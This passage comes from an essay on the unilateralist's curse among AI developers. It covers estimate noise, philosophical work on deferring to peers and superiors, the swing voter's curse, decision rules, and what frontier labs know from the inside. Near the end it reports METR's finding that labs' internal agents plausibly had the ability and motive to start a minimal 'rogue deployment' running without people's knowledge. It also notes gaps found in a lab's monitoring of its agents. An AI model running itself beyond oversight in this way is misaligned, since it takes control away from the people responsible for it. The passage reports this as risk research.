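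Neither study involved AI developers, and companies' estimates may be less noisy than individuals'. If four people have independent errors with noise of 2 and their company acts on the average of their estimates, the noise falls to 1, and the chance of wrongly acting when V = −1 falls from 31% to 16%. That benefit shrinks if the four share misconceptions, and disappears if a founder can overrule the other three.

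Developers' responses to test results would be better evidence. Suppose a safety test lowers a noisy developer's raw estimate by one point. If the developer has a prior standard deviation of 1 and knows its noise has a standard deviation of 2, its final belief should fall by 0.2 points. If it thinks the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, its belief will fall by 0.8 points. A developer with unrecognised noise would therefore make large revisions and often reverse them later, whereas one relying on a favourable prior would hardly change its belief. Internal risk assessments written before and after major tests could distinguish the two.

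Comparing developers could also help. If careful and noisy developers with the same prior all made the right adjustment, their final beliefs about a single initiative would have a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. If they all took their estimates at face value, the noisy group's beliefs would be four times as scattered as the careful group's. However, there are few frontier developers, and differences in their priors would also scatter their beliefs.

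Someone could learn about developers' priors by asking each one, before a test, what result would make it stop. A poorly informed developer with a favourable prior would name an extreme result or be unable to name one. It would also be useful to read what a developer's founders wrote about the risks before they had any models to test.

Even without such records, it seems likely that many developers' priors favour building, since people who expected AI to do more harm than good had less reason to start an AI company. The objection is strongest for a developer that is sceptical of the initiative and knows it is poorly informed, but has still acquired the means to go ahead. A company might be in that position if it believed its rivals would build the technology anyway, but that would be an unusual reason to enter the field.

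## Peers, superiors and whose belief should give way

A poorly informed actor can find out what better-informed actors think and change its mind, instead of relying only on its prior. Since about 2000, philosophers have closely debated how far it should do so, mostly using examples like horse races and restaurant bills. Whether it should hold back while still disagreeing is a separate question.

Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well placed to answer it. A superior is better placed, and an inferior is worse placed. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, requires peers to have the same evidence and to be about equally good at assessing it. Elga's definition depends only on who you think would be right if the two of you disagreed about a claim. The other person is your peer if you think you would be equally likely to be mistaken, and your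 superior if you think they would more likely be right. This definition suits AI developers better, because they never have quite the same evidence. A lab with more data and a forecaster with better judgment could be peers in Elga's sense.

A modest difference in reliability can matter a lot when two actors disagree. Suppose one answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and the other 80%. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 26% of questions, and the better actor will be right on 69% of those questions. If the better actor errs only where the other errs too, it will be right every time they disagree.

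### More data or better analysis

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database expert deserves deference because she has more information, and an analyst expert because she is better at working out what one fact implies about another. This difference between information and judgment affects what an inferior should do.

Suppose a weather forecaster whose judgment you trust completely puts the chance of rain at 5%, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. Elga advises you to believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew about the seeding. If Q is her set of probabilities and X is your extra information, your probability for rain should be Q(rain | X), her probability for rain given X. If she already has all your information, this is her own figure. If she has excellent data but is drunk, you should want her data more than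 her conclusion.

When a lab has better data and an outside forecaster has better judgment, both should want to know what the forecaster would conclude from the lab's data, rather than simply adopt the other's estimate. If the lab keeps its data secret, they can only guess what that conclusion would be.

### When peers disagree

Elga argues that peers should give each other's conclusions the same weight as their own. Imagine that you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a series of close horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own answer each time you disagreed. After twenty disagreements, you would be about 95% sure that you had been right more often than your friend, even though nobody had checked the results. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that you should be only 50% confident each time.

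Kelly replies that Elga's view ignores the evidence itself. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a 30% chance that some hypothesis is true. Both misread it, and one arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. If they give each other equal weight, they will settle on 80%, and Elga's view seems to make that reasonable even though neither had good grounds for confidence. Under Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, they should consider both the original evidence and the conclusion each drew from it. On this view, opinions are evidence, like the colour of litmus paper, but they shouldn't cancel all the other evidence.

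Kelly (2006) argued in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that a peer's disagreement does not by itself undermine a belief you have carefully examined. The later paper gives peers more influence. In one of its examples, a mathematician who has found a valid proof should still become less confident in it when colleague after colleague independently declares it unsound.

Kelly seems right that the evidence continues to matter, but telling a lab that has misread a safety test to follow the evidence won't help much, because it will usually think it has read the test correctly. It can go through the test again with its peer, and if they still disagree and neither finds a mistake, giving both readings equal weight is a sensible default. Kelly agrees that someone who knows only the two opinions, and so can't recheck the test, can reasonably split the difference.

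Anyone who is sure enough of an answer can also refuse to count those who reject it as peers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives an example in which you think Taylor is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether global warming is happening. But you are so confident it is happening that, if she denied it, you would be 95% sure she was wrong.

The philosopher David Christensen responds to this problem by requiring people to explain a disagreement on independent grounds, without relying on their own answer to the disputed question. Under this rule, a lab that thinks its next model is safe can't dismiss a critic because she wrongly thinks it is dangerous. The lab could instead point to her record on other questions, or to test results she hasn't seen.

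This requirement still lets people reject absurd answers. Elga discusses Christensen's case in which you and a friend split a modest restaurant bill, and you calculate $28 each while your friend calculates $280. You can favour your own answer because, even before doing the sum, you would have expected anyone whose answer struck you as absurd to be wrong. If your friend finds your answer equally absurd, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such cases before, your confidence in your own answer should return to 50%.

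People who disagree about almost everything relevant can lack independent grounds for judging each other's reliability. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. If Ann sets all of that aside, she has no clear basis for judging how reliable Beth is on abortion. Elga concludes that Ann need not count Beth as a peer, and accepts that people will therefore defer most to those who already share their outlook. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to reduce the unilateralist's curse, because an optimistic lab that treats only other optimists as peers will hear little that could change its mind.

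### When someone else knows better

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that a superior's belief should replace your own reasons on the question. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) explains this replacement, which philosophers call preemption, with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops without weighing her hurry against the cost of a ticket. She still has those reasons, but she doesn't use them.

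The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. If you make up your own mind first and then lean towards the superior's answer, your error rate falls to hers when you end up agreeing with her but stays at your own higher rate when you still overrule her. You can therefore match her record only by never overruling her. Zagzebski adds a comparison between people and rats predicting whether a light will flash green, which it does 75% of the time. The rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about three quarters of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time.

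Bias strengthens the case for deferring to someone with better judgment. Lackey describes someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. Weighing the colleague's opinion would require the same poor judgment, so it seems better to take her word. A developer that could gain or lose billions of dollars on a launch may have a similar reason not to weigh an outside warning against its own opinion.

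Lackey nevertheless rejects preemption. A person raised in a white supremacist group could sincerely judge that she would do better to believe what the group teaches, and Zagzebski's view would then make those beliefs rational. A churchgoer who regards a pastor as a moral authority would have to accept the pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men, because the churchgoer would have set aside all the evidence against it. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisors, whose testimony is evidence to weigh alongside everything else we know.

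Raz's argument assumes that you have no other relevant information. Suppose you are right 80% of the time and the superior 90%, but on a fifth of the questions you have special knowledge and are right 99% of the time. If you can tell which questions those are, and she is still right 90% of the time on them, you should follow your own answer there and hers elsewhere. You will then be right about 92% of the time, more often than she is.

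Full deference is correct when your own evidence adds nothing once you know what the superior believes. If she gives a claim H probability s, and your evidence is E, the condition is

P(H | her probability is s, and E) = s.

Deferring to someone makes sense if she has all of your evidence and responds to it properly. A good record is not enough. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) connects deference with calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. But a forecaster who says 30% every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, and anyone who can see a storm coming should still ignore her forecast.

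The same condition applies to estimates of V. A late entrant with noise of 2 should defer fully to a leading lab with noise of 0.5 if the entrant's error is just the lab's error plus unrelated noise. If their errors are independent, it should keep the 6% weight on its own estimate worked out earlier. Even then, full deference would leave the entrant with noise of 0.50, compared with 0.49 for the best combination of the two estimates. The choice between Zagzebski and Lackey matters more when the developers' noise levels are closer. If the entrant had noise of 1 and the lab 0.8, full deference would leave the entrant with noise of 0.8, compared with 0.62 for the best combination.

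An actor may also be unsure whether the other is a superior. Suppose the actor gives a danger a 20% chance and a lab gives it 2%. If the actor is 80% sure that it should defer fully to the lab, would otherwise keep its own figure, and learns nothing about the lab's reliability from the 2% itself, its estimate should be 5.6%. The lab may also doubt its own judgment. *Deference done better* shows that the most popular formulas for deference become inconsistent when experts are less than certain that they deserve deference. It proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using their opinions instead of your own. This test is demanding because an actor might trust a lab's estimates in most cases but not when the lab dismisses a catastrophe.

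Roussos points out that full deference also fails when several superiors disagree. Nobody can assign both a 2% and a 10% chance to the same catastrophe, so the actor again has to weight the superiors' estimates.

### Why rivals can keep disagreeing

A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann seems to rule out lasting disagreement. If two people start with the same prior, update it rationally on their evidence, and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality, their conclusions must be the same. Common knowledge means that each person knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

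Suppose two labs both start with a 10% chance that a planned model is dangerous. The first runs tests that raise its figure to 25%, and the second runs different tests that raise its figure to 40%. When they exchange figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. The first lab's tests tripled the odds of danger, from 1:9 to 1:3, and the second lab's multiplied them by six. If the two sets of results are independent given whether the model is dangerous, both labs should multiply the original odds by 18 and agree on 67%, which is higher than either lab's earlier figure.

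Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much with the unilateralist's curse, because real actors rarely share a prior and can't easily make their honest estimates common knowledge. Both problems seem likely among AI companies. If the lab that reported 40% had started at 2%, its tests must have multiplied the odds by about 33, and the other lab would badly underestimate the strength of those tests by assuming a factor of six. A company might also play down a danger to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to slow a competitor. If its rivals suspect this, they will discount its figures even when it is honest.

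Even if every premise held, the labs might still be wrong. Two labs with the same overly hopeful prior could agree on an overly hopeful answer.

### One lab, three rankings

Imagine a lab that is deciding whether to build its next model, and an outside institute that studies AI safety and international politics. The lab is the superior on what current models can do, and therefore on what the next one will probably be able to do. The two are peers on alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The lab is the inferior on world politics. The figures below are invented. The last column shows what both should believe if they defer fully to the superior where there is one and split the difference where they are peers.

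| | Lab | Institute | After deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will be able to cause a catastrophe | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| If so, its safety training will fail and it will cause one | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| A rival state would build the same model anyway, with the same result | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the lab goes ahead | 8% | 16% | 20% |
| Chance that stopping would prevent a catastrophe | 0.8% | 8% | 10% |

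After deferring question by question, the lab and the institute should both think a catastrophe more likely than either did at first, because the lab had underestimated the chance that safety training would fail and the institute had underestimated the model. Anyone who ranked the lab as superior overall would adopt its estimate of a 0.8% chance that stopping would help, and anyone who treated the two as peers overall would settle on 4.4%. Both figures are well below 10%.

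The philosophers differ on some of these rows. On the model's abilities, Zagzebski would have the institute adopt the lab's 80%. Lackey would let it stop short of that, which makes sense if it has seen something the lab missed, such as a weakness that appears only when outsiders use the models. On safety training, Elga's view gives 25%. If the published experiments support 40%, Kelly would want both to end up closer to that. At 40%, the chance of catastrophe would be 32%. Christensen would forbid the lab to reject the institute as a peer merely because the institute's figure is so high.

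The lab may find world politics the hardest case to accept, since its technical success could make it sound authoritative on everything. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, uses Nathan Ballantyne's term "epistemic trespassing" for judging matters outside one's field. Satta also reports Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts who do this should qualify what they say when listeners might take it for expert testimony. A lab that tells a government its rivals will never slow down should probably qualify that claim in this way.

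Even these three rankings are too coarse. The lab may know best how hard the model is to copy, which partly determines whether a rival state could build it, while the institute is better placed to judge whether that state would be willing to stop. Rankings also change with circumstances. Elga gives the example of a friend who can't think straight in hot weather, and a lab's staff might judge a model well in most months but badly in the week before a launch. If the lab then gave the institute its test results, the lab would lose its advantage in data, and the institute might turn out to interpret them better.

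## When a less informed developer should refrain

A late entrant may study everything a leading lab has told it and still think the next step is worth taking. Even so, it may have good reason to hold back, because its choice changes the outcome only in circumstances where V is likely to be lower than it would otherwise expect.

### The decisive case

Suppose several actors are deciding, without consulting one another, whether to go ahead with an initiative that any one of them could set off. If one goes ahead, the initiative will happen whatever the others do, so each actor's choice matters only if all the others decline. An actor that cares about the result should therefore base its choice on how good the initiative would be if every other capable actor had considered it and declined, even if it thinks that case unlikely.

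Sensible bidders in auctions do something similar, called bid shading, by offering what they would think the item was worth if they learned they had won. Bostrom and colleagues also apply the reasoning in reverse to actors with a veto. A veto makes a difference only if everyone else wants to proceed, so an actor considering one should treat the others' approval as evidence for proceeding.

How much an actor should lower its estimate because others have declined depends on who they are. A leading lab's refusal could justify lowering it a great deal, but a poorly informed actor's refusal justifies little change.

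### A well-informed actor and a badly informed one

Suppose two actors, A and B, are considering an initiative that is equally likely to be good or bad. Going ahead with a bad initiative would be as serious a mistake as passing up a good one. Each actor receives a private signal about which it is. A's signal is right 90% of the time and B's 60%, and their errors are independent.

B sees a good sign, which by itself makes the initiative 60% likely to be good. But B's choice matters only if A holds back, and if A follows its evidence, it holds back only after a bad sign. When the initiative is good, B sees a good sign and A sees a bad one 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1). When it is bad, this happens 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). The odds that the initiative is good are therefore 6 to 36, or a 1 in 7 chance, and B should hold back.

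After a bad sign, B has even less reason to act, so it should never act. A's choice then always decides the outcome, so A can follow its own evidence. Neither can improve the result by changing its behaviour alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. If both followed their own signs, they would go ahead with 46% of bad initiatives and miss 4% of good ones, an average error of 25%. If B never acted, they would go ahead with 10% of bad initiatives and miss 10% of good ones.

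Leaving B's evidence unused does not make the decision worse in this example, because A's sign would outweigh it even if B told A what it had seen.

B should hold back even if the gap in reliability is smaller than this. If B were right 85% of the time, the chance that the initiative was good would still be only 39% when B saw a good sign and A held back. It reaches 50% only when B is as reliable as A. Stakes can change the answer, but only if they are very uneven. B should act on a good sign if missing a good initiative would be more than six times as bad as going ahead with a bad one. Above 13.5 times, A should go ahead even after a bad sign, because the initiative would be worth the risk even if B had seen a bad sign too.

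Because real evidence varies in strength, a less informed developer might occasionally see something strong enough to justify acting. Suppose V comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, as in the basic model, and A has noise of 0.5. If B has noise of 1, then in the stable outcome A acts on any estimate above about 0.03, while B acts only on one above 1.73. If both had noise of 1, they would share a threshold of 0.54. If B has noise of 2 and A still has 0.5, B's threshold rises to about 7.4, and B would see an estimate that high about once in two thousand initiatives.

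### The swing voter's curse

In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) found the same logic in elections. In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative whose cost is either high or low. Everyone prefers the alternative if the cost is low and the status quo if it is high. At least one voter knows the cost, and the rest think there is a 90% chance that it is high.

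Uninformed voters should abstain, even if they think the status quo is 90% likely to be the better choice. If they all vote for the status quo, one of them can change the result only when somebody has voted for the alternative, and only informed voters who know that the alternative's cost is low would do that. Each uninformed voter should therefore vote for the alternative instead. But if they all switch, the same reasoning favors the status quo again. If they all abstain, the informed voters decide, and an uninformed voter who joined in could change the result only by cancelling out a lone informed vote.

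A developer that holds back is like a voter who abstains, but the developer has fewer options. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also consider partisans, who support one side whatever the facts. Some uninformed voters should then vote for the side with fewer partisans, to offset the imbalance, while the rest abstain. In one example, 36% of people always support one candidate, 28% always support the other, and a tenth of the independents are informed. About two thirds of the independents then abstain. A late entrant can't offset a rival that is determined to go ahead, because restraint by other developers doesn't cancel the rival's decision.

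*Aggregating Information by Voting* compares abstaining with relying on professional advice. It also points out that when few people vote, each may have good reason to think that hardly anyone else knows more. This makes the lesson harder to apply to frontier AI, which has so few developers that almost any of them could think the same.

People seem able to follow the logic when they know how little they know. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), participants drew a ball from one of two jars, then either voted on which jar it was or abstained. Those who drew a red or yellow ball knew the answer, while those who drew a white one learned nothing. Participants overall behaved broadly as if they understood the curse, though they didn't fully adjust for it. But someone holding a white ball could hardly mistake it for evidence, whereas a badly informed developer has test results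 and arguments that may look much like a well-informed developer's.

### Why equals have to randomise

When everyone is equally reliable, there is no obvious candidate to hold back. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* works through this case with scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery. Suppose there are n of them and each one's sign is right with probability p. If all the others follow their signs, a scientist who sees a good sign and is decisive should put the chance that publication is good at

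1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2)).

With fifteen scientists who are each right 75% of the time, this probability is less than one in a million, so nobody should publish. But the argument is circular, because if nobody would publish regardless of what they saw, the others' silence is no longer evidence, and a scientist with a good sign should publish after all.

The scientists' behaviour is stable only if they randomise. If all fifteen use the same strategy, each one who sees a good sign publishes with a probability of about 15%. At that rate, the others' silence is just informative enough to leave a scientist who sees a good sign indifferent between publishing and not.

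If everyone followed their own sign, the group would release a harmful paper 99% of the time. Randomising avoids this but is still a poor way to decide. The fifteen would release a harmful paper 43% of the time and suppress a good one 18% of the time, an average error of about 30%. Letting any one of them decide alone would give an error of 25%, so Armstrong's guess about the value of different roles is right in this case. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

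Unequal information can make the problem easier. If one of the fifteen were right 90% of the time, and all of them knew who it was, the other fourteen should never publish, and the error rate would fall to 10% without any voting or discussion. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculations that ideal actors would need to avoid the unilateralist's curse. A developer that is clearly less informed needs much less calculation, since it only has to recognise that it is less informed and leave the decision to someone else.

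### Which decision rule works best

Actors that can communicate have more options. Suppose five actors can each go ahead. One has noise of 0.5, the other four have noise of 1, and their errors are independent and unbiased.

| Rule | Goes ahead when V = −1 | Misses out when V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 51% | 0.001% |
| An actor chosen at random decides | 13% | 13% |
| The best informed decides | 2.3% | 2.3% |
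| The best informed acts above 0, the others only above 2 | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Simple average of the estimates | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Estimates pooled by precision | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Letting anyone act is by far the best rule when V = +1 and by far the worst when V = −1. Someone who thought almost every initiative was good, or that missed benefits were much worse than accidents, could reasonably prefer it. If harms and benefits are equally large and equally likely, it is the worst rule in the table.

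Leaving the decision to the best-informed actor removes most of the danger but ignores what the others know. Four actors with a precision of 1 together have as much information as one with a precision of 4, which is why even a majority vote does slightly better. Pooling reduces the error to about a tenth of the best-informed actor's, but it requires the actors to exchange honest estimates and know how reliable each one is.

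Voting loses its advantage if the other four developers are much worse informed. If their estimates had noise of 2, a majority vote would wrongly approve the initiative 10% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the best-informed developer decided alone and 1.3% if all five pooled their estimates, weighted by precision.

Bias in the best-informed actor strengthens the case for a vote. Suppose the best-informed of the original five overestimates V by half a point on average, perhaps because it would profit from going ahead. If it decides alone, its chance of wrongly proceeding rises from 2.3% to 16%, no better than one of the other four would do. The majority would still be wrong only 3% of the time, and the pooled estimate less than 2%. A late entrant that leaves the decision to a leading lab is therefore relying on the lab's impartiality as well as its knowledge. It could avoid some of that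 risk by refusing to act alone while still pressing for a joint decision.

### Whether people hold back in practice

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people decide when any one member of a group can impose an outcome on the rest. They were partly prompted by the team that synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome when other researchers might have refrained. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Everyone in a group had the same goal but different information.

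The participants often imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But sometimes they didn't impose an outcome that looked good, because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result. The first tendency was usually stronger, so they imposed outcomes too often. Their dislike of sole responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could impose an outcome and they knew that the stakes were high.

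The fifth experiment was a game that closely resembles the problem of unequal information. Baldava describes it in *Unilateralist*, a simulation made for a Santa Fe Institute course. One of two boxes, A or B, contains a reward. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses box B. Each player privately receives a hint with a stated reliability of between 51% and 100%, and decides how reliable a hint must be before it will choose B. A player with a 60% hint therefore knows that its information is poor and that another player may well have better.

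The best bar follows from decisive-case reasoning. Let t be a bar that all n players share, and treat every reliability from 50% to 100% as equally likely. A player then stays with box A with probability t² if the reward is in B, and t(2 − t) if it is in A. A player whose hint for B is exactly at the bar should be indifferent when all the others have stayed with A, so

t × (t²)^(n − 1) = (1 − t) × (t(2 − t))^(n − 1).

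The bar in the solution rises steeply with the number of players, because someone else in a larger group is more likely to have an excellent hint. The bars people set hardly rose, according to Baldava's approximation of the data for a one-cent reward.

| Players | Average bar people used | Best shared bar |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 74% |
| 10 | 76% | 89% |
| 40 | 77% | 96% |

If forty players all used a bar of 77%, they would wrongly open box B 89% of the time when the reward was in A. With a bar of 96%, they would make that mistake 6% of the time, and would miss the reward only 4% of the time when it was in B.

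In Baldava's approximation, raising the reward to a dollar raised people's bars by about four points, although the best bar doesn't depend on the reward. Groups of three would then be too cautious, with bars of about 80%, while groups of forty would still be much too bold. This fits the finding that a sense of responsibility helps most in small groups with high stakes.

Frontier AI is such a case, which is mildly encouraging. Unlike developers, though, the players knew exactly how reliable their hints were. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which firms handled the winner's curse impressively well, so companies may reason better than individuals. But firms in repeated auctions can learn from overpaying, while a developer might not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

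### What B has to know about A

B has to expect A to be the better judge, but it doesn't have to be certain. Suppose B thinks A might be right 90% of the time or might be no better than a coin toss. B's decision depends on A's average reliability across these two possibilities, so B should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that A is right 90% of the time.

It is more dangerous for B to misjudge its own reliability. If B wrongly believed that it was right 95% of the time, then after seeing a good sign it would put the chance that the initiative was good at 68%, even in the decisive case, and would go ahead. The group would again act on 46% of bad initiatives. The opposite mistake is also harmful. If A and B each thought the other was the better judge and left the decision to it, neither would act, and they would miss every good initiative.

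A's restraint must also reflect evidence of risk. A company may hold back because it lacks money or chips, has other plans, or hasn't considered the initiative yet. If there is a 50% chance that A would have held back for reasons like these whatever its evidence showed, then the initiative is 46% likely to be good in the decisive case, given B's good sign. If that chance is above 60%, B should follow its own evidence. A late entrant should find out why a leading lab held back before treating its restraint as a warning.

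### What to infer when the leading labs go ahead

The leading labs, including some that have called for the field to slow down, continue to train and release more powerful models. If A acted only on its evidence, this would be reassuring, and after seeing A go ahead with an initiative, B should think it 90% likely to be good. But a lab may also go ahead because it fears losing its position to a rival.

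Suppose that with some probability A goes ahead whatever its evidence, and otherwise goes ahead only if its evidence favors doing so. Before looking at its own evidence, B should then reason as follows.

| Chance that A goes ahead regardless | Chance the initiative is good if A goes ahead | Chance it is good if A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 54% | 10% |

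Under competitive pressure, A's decision to go ahead is almost no evidence of safety. Its restraint is still as informative as before, because A holds back only when it has seen a bad sign and has not given in to the pressure. A late entrant can therefore infer little about safety from leading labs continuing to build. It should give much more weight to one of them giving up revenue by refusing to release a particular system, provided the lab has no commercial reason to refuse.

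Even a sincere judgment by a leading lab is only about its own project. A second developer brings risks of its own. The basic model describes this badly because it assumes that V is the same whoever acts, so B's choice makes no difference once A has gone ahead. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, argues that actors who make more errors in judging an initiative will also make more in carrying it out. A leading lab might be right that its monitoring and security staff let it deploy a model safely, but a newcomer with neither would be wrong to deploy the same model.

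The post adds that acting alone is evidence of being one of the more error-prone actors. This depends on how often such initiatives are bad. If A and B both follow their own signs and half of all initiatives are good, a lone actor is equally likely to be A or B. If four in five are bad, the lone actor is B 71% of the time. The post also says that acting much earlier than anyone else suggests the actor has moved too soon.

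As the post acknowledges, decisive-case reasoning is also limited when several actors make a difference together but none does so alone. Ten late entrants might each conclude that one more developer would hardly affect the race, yet together speed it up considerably. Each should consider what would happen if all the developers in its position made the same choice.

A late entrant that stays well behind the leaders can at least see what happened when they released similar systems. Those releases are little help if it plans something no leading lab has done, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) at a level of capability where everyone else has kept them private. If the leaders could have published such weights and chose not to because of the danger, the late entrant is in B's position and should refrain.

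## What frontier labs know from the inside

Leading labs have far more evidence than anyone else, but most of it is about how capable today's models are and how quickly they are improving. The risk of catastrophe also depends on systems that nobody has built yet. A late entrant that defers to a leading lab assumes that the lab knows more about that risk too.

### What a lab can see

Leading labs can study models that nobody else has. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system it called Model 2, which appeared more powerful than its Mythos models and which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

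Frontier labs can also learn where the technology is heading well before others do. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recalls that a research project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results in mid-2023. The results persuaded the team that it could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so a few people had more than a year's notice of a major change in AI.

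A lab's training records include how much computing power it used for each kind of training and the test scores it expects from its next model. Anyone who can compare those forecasts with the later results can tell how well the lab predicts its models' scores.

Labs often learn of incidents first, but only if they notice them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic did not notice at the time. When it did, it had to revise an earlier risk rating for the worse. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), two outside groups found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) during a three-week exercise. A lab's lack of recorded incidents is therefore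 weak evidence of safety unless its monitoring is good.

Labs can measure how much AI is helping their own research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents did much of that work. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Very little of the work that researchers handed to agents was high-level planning.

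### Which parts of the risk this evidence clarifies

An estimate of catastrophic risk has at least five parts, and a lab's advantage varies a lot between them.

| Part of the estimate | What a lab can observe | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| What current models can do | Tests and daily use, including of unreleased models | Large |
| How current models tend to behave | Misbehaviour in training, tests and internal use | Fairly large, if models behave normally when tested |
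| How fast models are improving | Scores of unreleased models, training records, forecasts | Large for the next year or so |
| How much stronger systems will behave | Trends from weaker models | Small |
| How society will respond | The lab's own plans and its talks with officials | Small |

The broadest outside study of the first two parts is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI models, spent 16 February to 16 March examining the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its findings in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies let it use their most capable internal models and told it how their staff used them. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group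 of agents running by themselves without people knowing. Someone with access only to public models would have had much more trouble establishing this, because the finding concerns what companies let their agents do internally.

Even so, the finding is about a minimal rogue deployment in early 2026. It is harder to know whether a much stronger system could keep one going and whether people would stop it in time, and the companies' records contain little evidence on either question.

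A simple calculation shows how much inside knowledge matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is the product of five factors, one for each row of the table, and an outsider's estimate of each is typically wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If the errors are independent, the outsider's overall estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. A lab that knew the first three factors exactly, but was as uncertain as the outsider about the other two, would typically be wrong by a factor of 4.7. Its precision (the inverse of the variance on the logarithmic scale) would be two and a half times the outsider's.

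But the last two factors are probably much more uncertain than the others. If everyone could easily be wrong about each of them by a factor of 10, the outsider's overall error would be a factor of 43 and the lab's a factor of 26. The lab's precision would then be only about a third higher. If their errors were independent, the lab's estimate should get 57% of the weight, far less than the 94% for a lab with noise of 0.5 compared with a late entrant with noise of 2.

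If models improve twice as fast, governments have half as long to respond to each new level of ability, so a lab can also learn something about society's response from its evidence about research speed. Research speed may therefore be the most important thing that labs know and others don't.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outsider might reasonably distrust a company's own account of its research speed. An embedded evaluator, an outside body with temporary access to a lab's internal models, data and staff, can check that account. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions.

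The most detailed result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

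*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That check would have given outsiders rare evidence of how one company was responding to the risk.

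Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

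| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

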